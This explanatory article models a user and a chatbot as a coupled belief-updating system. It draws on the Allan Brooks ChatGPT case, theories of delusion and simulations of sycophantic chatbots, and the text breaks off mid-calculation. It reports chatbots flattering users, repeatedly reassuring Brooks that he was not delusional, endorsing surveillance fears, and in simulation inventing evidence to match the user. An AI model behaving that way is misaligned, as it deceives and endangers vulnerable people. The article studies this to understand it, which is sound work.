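# Modeling a user and a chatbot as a coupled belief-updating system

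## What is the feedback loop between a user and a chatbot?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes each reply by predicting, piece by piece, what text should follow the conversation so far. The conversation includes the user's messages, so what the user believes and types affects the reply. The reply may then change what the user believes, and therefore what they type next. Researchers who model the pair as a coupled belief-updating system study this whole loop, whereas most earlier discussion focused on a fault in the chatbot or a weakness in the user.

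The subject drew wide attention in 2025, when journalists and psychiatrists described people who had become certain of false and often fantastic things during long conversations with chatbots. Some believed they had overturned physics, others that the chatbot was sentient or that security agencies were watching them. The press calls this "AI psychosis". As Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean overview of the evidence, the phrase is a descriptive name, not a diagnosis, for psychotic experiences that long chatbot conversations trigger, amplify or shape. Psychosis is a state in which a person loses some contact with reality, and a delusion is a firm belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. People who have had such an episode often prefer the word "spiralling", according to eNCA's *'I applied to be pope'*. Modelers use "delusional spiral" for a stretch of conversation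 in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

### One conversation, turn by turn

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video on it with his son. Milton (2026) reconstructs what followed in *Man vs. Machine*. Brooks remarked that existing mathematics looked like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Encouraged, he made the bolder suggestion that numbers themselves might change over time, and the praise grew stronger. Thirty-six messages after his first question about pi, ChatGPT placed him among "the most advanced thinkers in physics, philosophy and systems theory".

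Brooks did tell ChatGPT about his doubts. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he had never finished high school, it answered that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either, turning a fact that should have counted against the theory into a point in its favor. By 15 May he was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them that his mathematics could break modern encryption. Almost nobody answered, which ChatGPT attributed to the seriousness of the findings. On 17 May it added that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable", and Brooks began checking the street through his curtains.

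The New York Times obtained the transcript. Its article, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*, reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, the chatbot agreed unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered Brooks as unique in 91%.

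Brooks consulted Google's chatbot Gemini twice. The first time, he described the theory in leading terms, and Gemini compared him to Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other, and the belief collapsed. The Times also gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. The test used only one transcript, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that the accumulated text accounted for much of ChatGPT's behaviour and that the fault was not unique to ChatGPT.

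### How far should a reply move a belief?

To say anything exact about such a loop one needs a measure of belief. A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it:

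posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use evidence that turns up with probability 3/5 if the hypothesis it favors is true and 2/5 if it is false, so the ratio is 1.5. They chose these values arbitrarily, as plausible ones. Suppose a user starts at 50% and receives a series of replies, each giving evidence of this strength for the same hypothesis.

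| Supporting replies | Odds | Log-odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.03 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 4.05 | 98.3% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 4.87 | 99.2% |

The log-odds column is the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, so each supporting reply adds the same amount, here about 0.41. An equally strong opposing reply subtracts that amount. An undecided person passes 99% once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12. For someone who starts at 1%, they must outnumber them by 23.

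Weak evidence also adds up. Nobody measured how much weight Brooks gave to each reassurance, but if he began undecided and 50 reassurances each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, together they would have made him about 99% confident.

The sum is valid only if each reply brings independent information, and the replies in his conversation did not. Fifty reassurances from one chatbot, all drawing on the same conversation, are closer to one witness repeating himself. If a chatbot agrees 86% of the time when an idea is good and 86% of the time when it is bad, the likelihood ratio of its agreement is 0.86/0.86, or 1, and the user's belief should not change. A user who treats the ratio as 1.5 would still become as confident as the table shows, even though the agreement gives him no information about whether the idea is good.

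### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, whether or not it is true. It comes largely from how companies train these systems. After a language model has learned to predict text, people rate samples of its replies, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company uses the ratings as a proxy for whether replies are accurate and good for the user. But Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological folie à deux* that raters, like everyone else, tend to prefer information that fits what they already think, and validation feels good in the moment. A reply that agrees therefore gets slightly higher ratings than an equally good one that does not, and over many rounds of training this makes the model more likely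 to agree. Users reinforce the tendency by returning to the chatbots that agree with them.

In late April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Brooks began his conversation about pi roughly a week later, so removing the most extreme version had not removed the tendency to flatter. A chatbot can contribute to a delusion without any plan to mislead the user. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot does not favor the false belief over the true one and merely validates whatever the user has just said, so any delusion that results is a by-product of the exchange.

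### Four pathways of influence

Influence in such a conversation can run along four pathways, including one from the chatbot to the user and one from the user to the chatbot. The chatbot's reply can raise or lower the user's confidence, and when the user writes a more confident message, the chatbot is likely to reply differently.

What a user has already said and done also affects what he can comfortably believe next. At ChatGPT's suggestion, Brooks had listed himself on LinkedIn as an independent researcher. He had also told his friends and written to government agencies. Each step made it harder for him to conclude that his ideas had no merit.

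The chatbot's replies also affect what it says next, because they remain in the text from which it predicts each new reply. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, calls chatbots "improv machines" that keep adding to the scene. A memory feature introduced that year let ChatGPT carry material from old chats into new ones.

In a conversation with a chatbot, all four pathways operate at once, and researchers can estimate the strength of each from chat logs. By comparison, a pamphlet can influence its readers without being changed by them, and a diary contains only what its owner writes in it.

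Dohnány and colleagues hypothesize that a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's expressed beliefs over a conversation, in a feedback loop they call bidirectional belief amplification. They compare it to *folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. The chatbot's "belief" here means the position its text expresses, which is all a model of the loop needs, and doesn't imply that the chatbot believes anything. They found the pattern in 300 simulated conversations, though a language model played the user. Mutual influence doesn't always make beliefs escalate, because they settle if each pass around the loop weakens the change.

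### Would the delusion have developed anyway?

A plausible rival explanation is that the person was already becoming ill and would have developed a delusion anyway, and the chatbot only supplied its content. People have had delusions about radio, television and satellites, and nobody thinks that using a radio persuaded them. Psychosis often begins after a trigger in a person with an underlying vulnerability, as the psychiatrist quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* observes, and the trigger can be a strong drug or the end of a relationship. Heavy chatbot use may even be a symptom, since a person in a manic state sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

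*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a hospital case that fits this account well. A man in his thirties became manic after taking a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. When he asked ChatGPT whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". His doctors consider the drugs the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. But he refused the antipsychotic they prescribed and cited the chatbot's advice as one reason. So a chatbot can affect how long an illness lasts even if something else started it.

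Other cases fit it less well. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports on a student with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he could predict the stock market and so shield Europe from American tariffs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Still, a first episode can occur in someone with no history of illness, and nobody can know whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient with new-onset psychosis who relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotics, so the chatbot's role in the relapse is unclear.

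Experts disagree even about whether Brooks was psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic. The speed of his recovery seems to favor the therapist's view, because a clinical delusion does not usually give way to half an hour of counterargument. His quick recovery also suggests that his conviction depended on continued support.

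Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, leave open whether the mechanism is new or an intensified form of an old one. They adopt a distinction between a chatbot that acts as a catalyst, where symptoms appear in a previously healthy person, and one that acts as an amplifier of existing symptoms. Both kinds of case may exist. The two explanations differ in what they predict would happen if the chatbot were less agreeable. If the chatbot only supplies content, the user should be just as certain, either of the same belief or of a different one.

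### How many cases are there?

The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to build, has the largest collection of reported cases. It had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries by May 2026, according to a BBC report that Hiru News reposted. The figure is a poor guide to how common such cases are. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts that the project's founder began by messaging people who had posted on Reddit about such experiences and inviting them to fill in an online form. Of the first ten or so who replied, six reported a death or a hospitalization. People who come forward this way are not a representative sample of chatbot users, the total grows with publicity, and there is no count of users to compare it with.

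Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients, covering December 2022 to April 2026, and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them, or 0.013%. By Lee's summary, the chatbot amplified existing distorted thinking in 18 of the 28 and was a catalyst in only three, which gives the rival explanation some support regarding onset. But 17 of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots only for everyday purposes. The count is probably too low, because records include chatbot use only if somebody mentions it.

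OpenAI's own estimate is far larger. The company reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people if 800 million use ChatGPT each week. Outsiders cannot check that number, and it includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT.

### What can a formal model settle?

These counts can't show whether the loop causes anything, but a formal model can help answer part of that question. Researchers specify how the user updates beliefs and how the chatbot picks its replies, then simulate the conversation thousands of times. If the simulated user becomes certain of something false, the assumed mechanism is sufficient to produce false certainty. Chandra and colleagues model the user as an ideal reasoner because, if even that user spirals, neither carelessness nor illness is necessary for a spiral. Researchers can also change one parameter, such as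 how often the chatbot agrees, and hold everything else fixed, which nobody could do with Brooks.

Such a model can't show how often spirals happen among real people. The modeler chooses the users' starting beliefs, the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversation, and the share of simulated users who end up deluded depends on those choices. A simulation also can't show that the loop, rather than an illness already under way, contributed to a particular patient's delusions. To show that, researchers need evidence about people, including some account of how delusions form without a chatbot.

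## How do Bayesian and predictive-processing theories explain delusions?

Hemsley and Garety published the first explicitly Bayesian analysis of delusions in 1986, according to *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). They suggested that a delusion can arise when something disrupts how a person combines new evidence with existing beliefs. Later theorists kept this idea but disagree about what goes wrong. A person might give surprises too much weight, collect too little evidence, discount evidence against his beliefs, or count the same evidence more than once.

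Most of the data come from people with schizophrenia, a disorder that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking. It is uncertain how far the findings apply to someone like Brooks, who may not have been psychotic.

### The precision-weighted update

Predictive processing is a general theory of how the brain works. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what arrived, to revise its predictions. The size of the revision depends on precision. Precision is the inverse of variance, and it expresses how reliable the brain takes a belief or a signal to be. When the belief concerns a quantity and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the rule is:

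new belief = old belief + weight × prediction error

weight = precision of evidence ÷ (precision of evidence + precision of old belief)

Suppose a man expects two passengers on his bus to look at him, and one morning eight do. The prediction error is 6. If his expectation has a precision of 4 and the observation a precision of 1, the error gets a weight of 1/5 and his new estimate is 3.2. In effect, he attributes most of the difference to chance. If the precisions are swapped, the error gets a weight of 4/5 and his estimate rises to 6.8, so after one morning he believes that people usually stare at him.

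The weight on the observation depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. If the expectation again starts with a precision of 4 and the observation with 1, the weight rises to 0.8 when the expectation's precision falls to 0.25 or when the observation's rises to 16. Both changes give an estimate of 6.8. But precisions add, so the man with the weak expectation ends up with a precision of 1.25 and is unsure of his new belief, while the man with the overrated observation ends up with 20 and is nearly certain. A researcher who measures only how far a belief moved cannot tell the two men apart.

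The theory also assumes that the brain repeats this process at many levels. Low levels process edges and sounds, while high levels process abstract ideas such as other people's intentions. Predictions pass down the hierarchy and prediction errors pass up, and the balance of precision can differ between levels.

### Prediction errors with too much weight

Earlier cognitive theories tended to treat strange perceptions and strange beliefs as separate problems. *Perceiving is believing* (Fletcher and Frith, 2009) proposed that both come from a single disturbance in how errors update beliefs. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) likewise treated psychotic symptoms as false inferences and explained them mainly in terms of precision.

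In the account that Sterzer and colleagues call canonical, the brain gives prior beliefs too little precision, sensory data too much, or both. Events that other people would ignore then produce large prediction errors, so they seem significant and in need of an explanation, which the delusion provides. Heinz and Kapur had earlier proposed a similar account, in which excess dopamine makes ordinary events seem important. Dopamine may be one of the chemicals the brain uses to signal precision, which would connect the two accounts. Corlett and others found further support in ketamine, which disturbs prediction errors and can produce a state resembling early psychosis in healthy volunteers.

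Some of the behavioral evidence comes from tasks on which people with psychosis do better than healthy people, which poor attention or low motivation could hardly explain. Several studies found them less susceptible to visual illusions, which exploit the viewer's expectations, though this result has not always replicated. Patients are also worse at smoothly following a moving target with their eyes but better at tracking it when it changes course unpredictably.

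Results from people without a diagnosis fit the theory less neatly. *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis* (2023) examined how precisely 363 people used prior expectations and sensory evidence, then repeated the analysis in 782 others. Those who reported more psychotic-like experiences were less precise in their use of both. This differs from the canonical imbalance, because if both precisions fell in the same proportion, the weight in the formula would not change.

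The canonical account also has trouble explaining why delusions persist, which is their most familiar feature. If the man on the bus keeps a weight of 0.8 and nobody looks at him the next day, his estimate drops from 6.8 to about 1.4. Someone who updates this way will have many strange ideas and abandon them quickly. Theorists have given persistence much less attention than onset. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) found 74 accounts that offer some reason why delusions last, but only two concentrated on that question.

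### Deciding on little evidence

Delusions may form because people settle on an explanation before they have enough evidence to correct it. Psychologists test this with the beads task. The experimenter shows two jars, one with 85 red and 15 blue beads and the other with the proportions reversed, then hides both and draws beads one at a time from one of them. The participant says when he has seen enough to name the jar. Researchers call it "jumping to conclusions" when he decides after one or two beads.

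This is less rash than it sounds. Drawing a red bead is about 5.7 times (85/15) as likely from the mostly red jar as from the other, so two red beads in a row make the mostly red jar 97% probable. Some experimenters use a harder version with a 60:40 split, where each bead has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Two matching beads then bring the probability to only 69%.

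Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias*, combined the results of 55 studies. People with psychosis asked for 1.4 to 1.7 fewer beads before deciding than the comparison groups did, and the gap with healthy people was about half a standard deviation. Between 48% and 60% of people with psychosis decided within two beads, compared with 29% of healthy participants.

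The link to delusions in particular is weaker. Patients with current delusions drew only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them. Among people with psychosis, the correlation between beads drawn and severity of delusions was −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and the margin of error included zero. *Jumping to Conclusions About the Beads Task* (Ross et al., 2015) also found a correlation of −0.10 among 1,754 people from the general population.

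Later reviews disagree. *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) separated patients more strictly by current symptoms. Patients with delusions were hastier than patients without them, who were no hastier than healthy people. This suggests that haste goes with delusions rather than with schizophrenia as such. But *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), which covers 42 studies and 7,604 people, mostly from the general population, reports no meaningful relationship between haste and delusional ideas in any group. It did find more haste among people with current delusions than in the general population. The two reviews are compatible if people tend to be hasty while they have a full delusion, but haste does not rise steadily with the number of odd ideas a person holds. *Jumping to Conclusions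 Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) found a similar pattern. Its 28 patients were hasty, while 35 delusion-prone people without a diagnosis were no hastier than 32 others.

It is not even certain that patients jump to conclusions more often than healthy people. In a single trial with 300 patients and 51 controls, 53% of the patients and 41% of the controls jumped to conclusions, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* also reports that jumping to conclusions was unrelated to how firmly the patients held their delusions.

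A participant may also stop early for reasons unrelated to inference, such as misunderstanding the instructions, forgetting earlier beads or wanting to go home. In most versions, there is also no penalty for a wrong guess. *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia* (Baker, Konova and colleagues, 2019) used a task designed to remove these problems. Participants started with $30, paid 30 cents for each bead and lost $15 for a wrong guess. They had to stay for at least half an hour, so rushing saved no time. Earlier beads stayed on the screen, and participants stated the probability of each jar after every draw.

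Among the 24 patients in the analysis, those with more severe delusions drew more beads, the opposite of what the jumping-to-conclusions theory predicts. Their stated probabilities also depended more on the beliefs they had formed early in the sequence. Under Bayes' rule the order of the beads makes no difference, so this dependence is a measurable departure from the rule. Patients as a group did draw fewer beads than healthy people once the researchers adjusted for delusions, but drawing fewer beads was associated with lower socioeconomic status. The sample is small, but the design is much better than the classic one, and the result is consistent with how a person with a delusion may keep looking for evidence yet barely revise their first impression in response to it.

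### Discounting evidence against a held belief

A person may collect plenty of evidence and give less weight to whatever contradicts him. On the log-odds scale, it takes one extra parameter to describe this:

change in log-odds = log-likelihood ratio, if the evidence supports the belief

change in log-odds = d × log-likelihood ratio, if the evidence opposes it

The disconfirmation weight, d, is 1 for an even-handed reasoner. Suppose an undecided person sees ten pieces of evidence for a claim and ten against it, all with a strength of 1.5. If d is 1, his belief in the claim stays at 50%. If d is 0.5, the ten opposing pieces cancel only five supporting ones, and his belief rises to 88%.

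In the usual experiment, people read a short scenario one sentence at a time and rate several interpretations after each sentence. The opening might suggest that a man running down a street is a thief, and later sentences show that he is late for a train. Participants show a bias against disconfirming evidence if they keep rating the first interpretation as plausible. Mclean and colleagues found eight such studies that met their criteria. In these studies, patients with current delusions showed more of the bias than patients with schizophrenia but no current delusions. People with other psychiatric illnesses showed no more of it than healthy people.

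This looks more specific to delusions than haste does, although the evidence comes from far fewer studies. A broader trait, the inflexibility of beliefs, is also associated with delusions. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, reports a medium association with the severity of delusions and a somewhat larger one with conviction. Part of this association is nearly true by definition, because psychiatrists diagnose a delusion partly by its resistance to evidence. The studies also compare people at one point in time, so they cannot show whether a low d produces delusions or having a delusion lowers d.

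Delusions could persist for several reasons. Sterzer and colleagues suggest that faulty prediction makes other people seem unreliable, and a person who distrusts everyone has a reason to ignore their objections. In some of the accounts that Lincoln and colleagues reviewed, finding an explanation after a period of confusion brings relief, which reinforces the belief whatever its content. Other accounts emphasize avoidance. For example, a man who stops taking the bus because he thinks people stare at him never has the uneventful ride that might reassure him.

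### Circular inference

In *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013), Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed a different fault. Signals travel both up and down the brain's hierarchy, so sensory evidence can raise an expectation that then comes back down looking like independent support for that evidence. Inhibition normally cancels these echoes, but when it is too weak relative to excitation, the signal reverberates and the brain counts it several times. An ascending loop turns what a person sees into an expectation, while a descending loop makes him see what he already expects.

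To test this, Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, gave 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 matched healthy people 240 rounds of a fishing game. Each round began with two baskets, whose relative size showed which of two lakes a fisherman preferred and served as the prior. The baskets then vanished, and the screen showed how many red and black fish each lake held, along with the red fish the fisherman had just caught. Participants marked on a scale how sure they were that the caught fish came from the left or the right lake.

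An ideal reasoner adds the log-odds from the fish to the log-odds from the baskets. If we leave out the participant's possible distrust of either source, the circular model has the form:

log-odds of the answer = (1 + a) × log-odds from the fish + (1 + b) × log-odds from the baskets

Here a and b are the numbers of extra counts. Suppose the baskets are equal, and 60% of the fish in the first lake are red, compared with 40% in the second. A red fish should make a participant 60% sure that it came from the first lake. If he counts that evidence five times, he will be 88% sure, as if he had seen five independent pieces of evidence.

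The experiment can separate overcounting from too much trust. Someone who trusts the fish completely still counts them once, so his log-odds should never rise faster than the evidence does. When the evidence was weak, the patients' log-odds rose faster than the evidence did. The circular model fit best, scoring 1,220 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters and on which lower is better. A model that allowed only for different degrees of trust scored 5,293, and plain Bayes scored 8,464. Patients overcounted the fish much more than healthy participants did, and among patients, overcounting correlated with the severity of delusions at 0.61.

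That correlation is far larger than any from the classic beads task, but the group was small and the researchers examined many symptoms, so the true figure may well be lower. The circular model also fit healthy participants' data better than rival models did. Some overcounting therefore seems normal, and patients differ in how much they overcount.

*Taking others into account* (2021) later added other people's opinions to the task. In this study, 35 patients and 40 healthy people guessed the color of the next marble from a jar. Each participant saw a small sample, along with the guesses and stated confidence of four other people, who each had a separate sample that the participant couldn't see. Circular inference again described the answers best. Patients counted their own sample more than once and gave too little weight to what the others thought, and the overcounting was related to most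 of their psychotic symptoms. The bias doesn't appear in every condition that affects perception and social life. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, which also tested people with autism, found no increase.

In these experiments, the echo occurs within one brain. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* contrasts this with an echo between two parties, which a conversation can produce.

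### Beliefs as attractors

All the proposals so far give a person a fixed bias. Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is connected*, argue that a delusion may instead come from several mild biases that reinforce one another. They describe the result as an attractor, a state that a system tends to return to after a disturbance, as a ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push.

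Adams, Vincent and colleagues simulated an agent that plays 250 rounds of a card game with an advisor. In each round the agent receives advice, chooses a blue or green card, and learns whether it chose correctly. It also decides whether to trust the advisor, and each decision makes the same one more likely in the next round, which they call a mental habit. The agent's belief about the advisor partly follows this habit, because its internal model treats advisors it distrusts as untrustworthy. So distrust makes the advisor seem dishonest, which encourages further distrust.

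Whether this becomes a trap depends on how reliable the agent considers the feedback. In one set of examples, the advisor was mostly dishonest for 125 rounds and mostly honest for the next 125. An agent that treated feedback as 90% reliable detected the change and made no false inferences. An agent that treated it as 75% reliable was wrong about the advisor in 41% of all rounds, though usually without much confidence. The researchers then gave this second agent a slightly negative mood, which made distrust more likely. It was wrong in 45% of rounds, was almost certain each time, and still distrusted the advisor after the 125 mostly honest rounds.

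The researchers then ran 972 agents with varied settings. They called an agent deluded if its beliefs about the advisor were often false, confidently held and rarely corrected in the next round. By this standard 31 agents, or 3.2%, became deluded, compared with 1.0% when the agents had no emotional states. Low reliability of feedback was necessary for a delusion, but no single setting was both necessary and sufficient. To simulate an antipsychotic drug, the researchers did a further run in which they lowered each agent's confidence in its own actions after its tenth false inference. Only five agents became deluded. Their habits remained as strong as before, but their beliefs began to respond to evidence again.

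The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce a fixed false belief, but it includes no patient data. The modelers built the link between distrusting someone and believing him untrustworthy into the agent, and the drug result depends on their assumption that dopamine signals confidence in one's actions. The simulation suggests one reason why laboratory biases might be small. The parameters varied smoothly across agents, yet the deluded agents formed a separate group, so a moderate difference in one parameter could greatly affect a few people and barely affect the rest. This also makes the theory harder to test, because a weak correlation in an experiment would be only weak evidence against it.

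### Are prior beliefs too weak or too strong?

In the canonical account, priors are too weak in psychosis. Baker's patients, who held on to their early beliefs, seem to have priors that are too strong, and much of the research on hallucinations also points that way. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* traces the idea that overly precise priors cause hallucinations to the first hierarchical theories. Sterzer and colleagues describe experiments that support this idea. People who hear voices are easier to condition into hearing a sound that isn't there, and they seem to rely more on prior expectations when they do. Psychotic patients who do not hallucinate lack these strong priors. In another study, amphetamine, which releases dopamine, increased people's reliance on expectations when they judged uncertain sounds.

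The two sides can be reconciled if the strength of priors differs by level. Priors may be weak at low levels, which makes perception unstable, and the brain may compensate by relying more on abstract beliefs at high levels. The man on the bus would then have a poor sense of how often strangers normally glance at him but a very firm belief that he is under surveillance. An experiment with ambiguous pictures gives this some support. Healthy volunteers prone to delusions relied less on prior knowledge about local details, while those prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge about both the details and the overall scene.

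Another way to reconcile the weak-prior and strong-prior proposals is to apply them to different stages of illness. Delusions are often still open to change in early psychosis and become rigid in chronic patients. Weak priors might let the idea arise, and the idea might then become a strong prior that shapes how the person interprets everything afterwards. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* combines both proposals, suggesting that perceptual priors are weakest early in the illness and that higher-level beliefs gain strength later. In Corlett and colleagues' account, as summarized by Lincoln and colleagues, a delusion might strengthen because each stray prediction error calls it to mind without contradicting it, and the brain then stores the memory again in a stronger form.

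Both reconciliations are plausible, but both were built partly to fit existing results. Sterzer and colleagues themselves warn that a theory flexible enough to explain everything is of little use. A fair test of the stage proposal would measure the same people before and after a delusion becomes fixed, but most of the evidence compares different people at one time.

Recent perceptual experiments also don't show a clean split between low-level and high-level priors. In *Predictive inference alterations in psychosis proneness are context-dependent*, 80 healthy adults tried to detect a faint visual signal and 62 others judged the direction of motion. In both tasks, people with more psychosis-like experiences were less sensitive to the evidence and relied more on cues about what was likely to appear, so a strong prior showed up at a low level. The influence of earlier trials, also a kind of prior,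 differed between the tasks. *Cross modality evidence for reduced choice history biases in psychosis prone individuals* (2022) found that psychosis-prone people were less swayed by their own previous choices. These studies measure several kinds of prior, and psychosis proneness may not affect them all in the same way.

Forgetting can also look like a weak prior. In Jardri and colleagues' study, patients gave the baskets less weight than healthy people did, but the baskets had disappeared by the time participants answered, and those with poorer working memory gave them less weight. Adams, Vincent and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on belief updating and found that people with schizophrenia tend to overreact to unexpected information and underreact to expected information, but many studies found no relation between these tendencies and delusions. The evidence that people with schizophrenia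 update beliefs differently is considerably better than the evidence that any one difference causes delusions.

### What each proposal would change in a model of conversation

A modeler can still use these proposals to decide how a simulated user should depart from Bayes' rule. Each proposal changes a different part of the sum that gives the user's log-odds after a series of replies. Two of them are hard to distinguish in practice. Giving a reply double weight and counting it twice both add 0.81 to the log-odds, where an ideal reasoner would add 0.41, so a modeler cannot tell which has happened from the user's stated confidence alone.

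| Proposal | Parameter in a model of conversation | Departure from an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Overweighted prediction errors | Weight on each reply's log-likelihood ratio | Above 1 |
| Deciding on little evidence | Confidence at which the user stops checking | Lower |
| Discounting contrary evidence | Disconfirmation weight, d | Below 1 |
| Circular inference | Number of times one reply enters the sum | More than once |
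| Attractors | Effect of current belief and habit on the weight of the next reply | Contrary replies count for less as the belief becomes established |
| Strong early beliefs | Weight on early replies relative to later ones | Above 1 |

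## Can an agreeable chatbot mislead a user who updates by Bayes' rule?

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot can mislead a user who applies Bayes' rule to every reply without error. Theories of delusion look for a fault in how a person handles evidence, and this user has none. His only mistake is to treat every reply as an impartial report, when the chatbot chooses some of them to please him. Chandra and colleagues call him naive. He becomes certain of a falsehood in a substantial share of conversations, and in half of them when the chatbot chooses every reply to please him.

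### One round of conversation

The simulated conversation is about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a herbal remedy works. Suppose it does not. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which he picks at random in proportion to his belief. If he is 70% sure that the remedy works, he says that it works in 70% of rounds and that it doesn't in the other 30%.
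2. The chatbot looks up two data points, such as the results of two small studies. Each study favors the remedy with probability 2/5. If the remedy did work, the probability would be 3/5.
3. The chatbot reports one result. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, so it picks one of the two studies at random and reports it correctly. With probability π it is sycophantic, and reports whatever would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion he has just stated, even if it has to invent the result.
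4. The user updates his belief by Bayes' rule, as if the report were impartial.

A favorable result therefore multiplies the user's odds that the remedy works by 1.5, and an unfavorable one divides them by 1.5.

The agreement rate, π, is smaller than the share of replies that agree with the user, because an impartial reply may agree by chance. When a user says the remedy works, an impartial chatbot supports him 40% of the time, and a chatbot with a π of 0.5 supports him 70% of the time. The 86% of messages in which ChatGPT agreed with Brooks is therefore not an estimate of π. If the model's other numbers applied to his conversation, 86% agreement with a false claim would correspond to a π of about 0.77. Nobody has tested whether they do apply.

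### What happened in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues started every user at 50% confidence in the falsehood and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. They counted a spiral as catastrophic if that confidence passed 99%.

When the chatbot was impartial, almost no users spiraled. As π increased, some users became nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood, although they had all started with the same belief and talked to the same kind of chatbot. The rate of catastrophic spirals was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. We would expect one half by symmetry, because a chatbot that only agrees strengthens whichever opinion the user first leans toward, and for an undecided user that opinion is as likely to be false as true.

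A sycophantic chatbot of this kind also invents results, so the false information, rather than the agreement, might have caused the spirals. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invents results just as often, but regardless of the user's opinion. It still caused some catastrophic spirals, but considerably fewer than the sycophantic one, so false information does more harm when it matches what the user has just said.

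### The tipping belief

A short calculation explains why users polarize. It is not Chandra and colleagues' own, but it uses their published settings.

Each reply moves the user's log-odds by the same amount, either toward the falsehood or away from it, so the user's belief follows a random walk. A user who starts undecided becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood once the steps toward it outnumber the steps away from it by 12.

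Take the impartial chatbot first. It supports the falsehood with probability 0.4 and opposes it with probability 0.6. Let x be the chance that supporting replies are ever one ahead. Either the first reply supports the falsehood, or it opposes it and the walk must then gain two steps, each with chance x:

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

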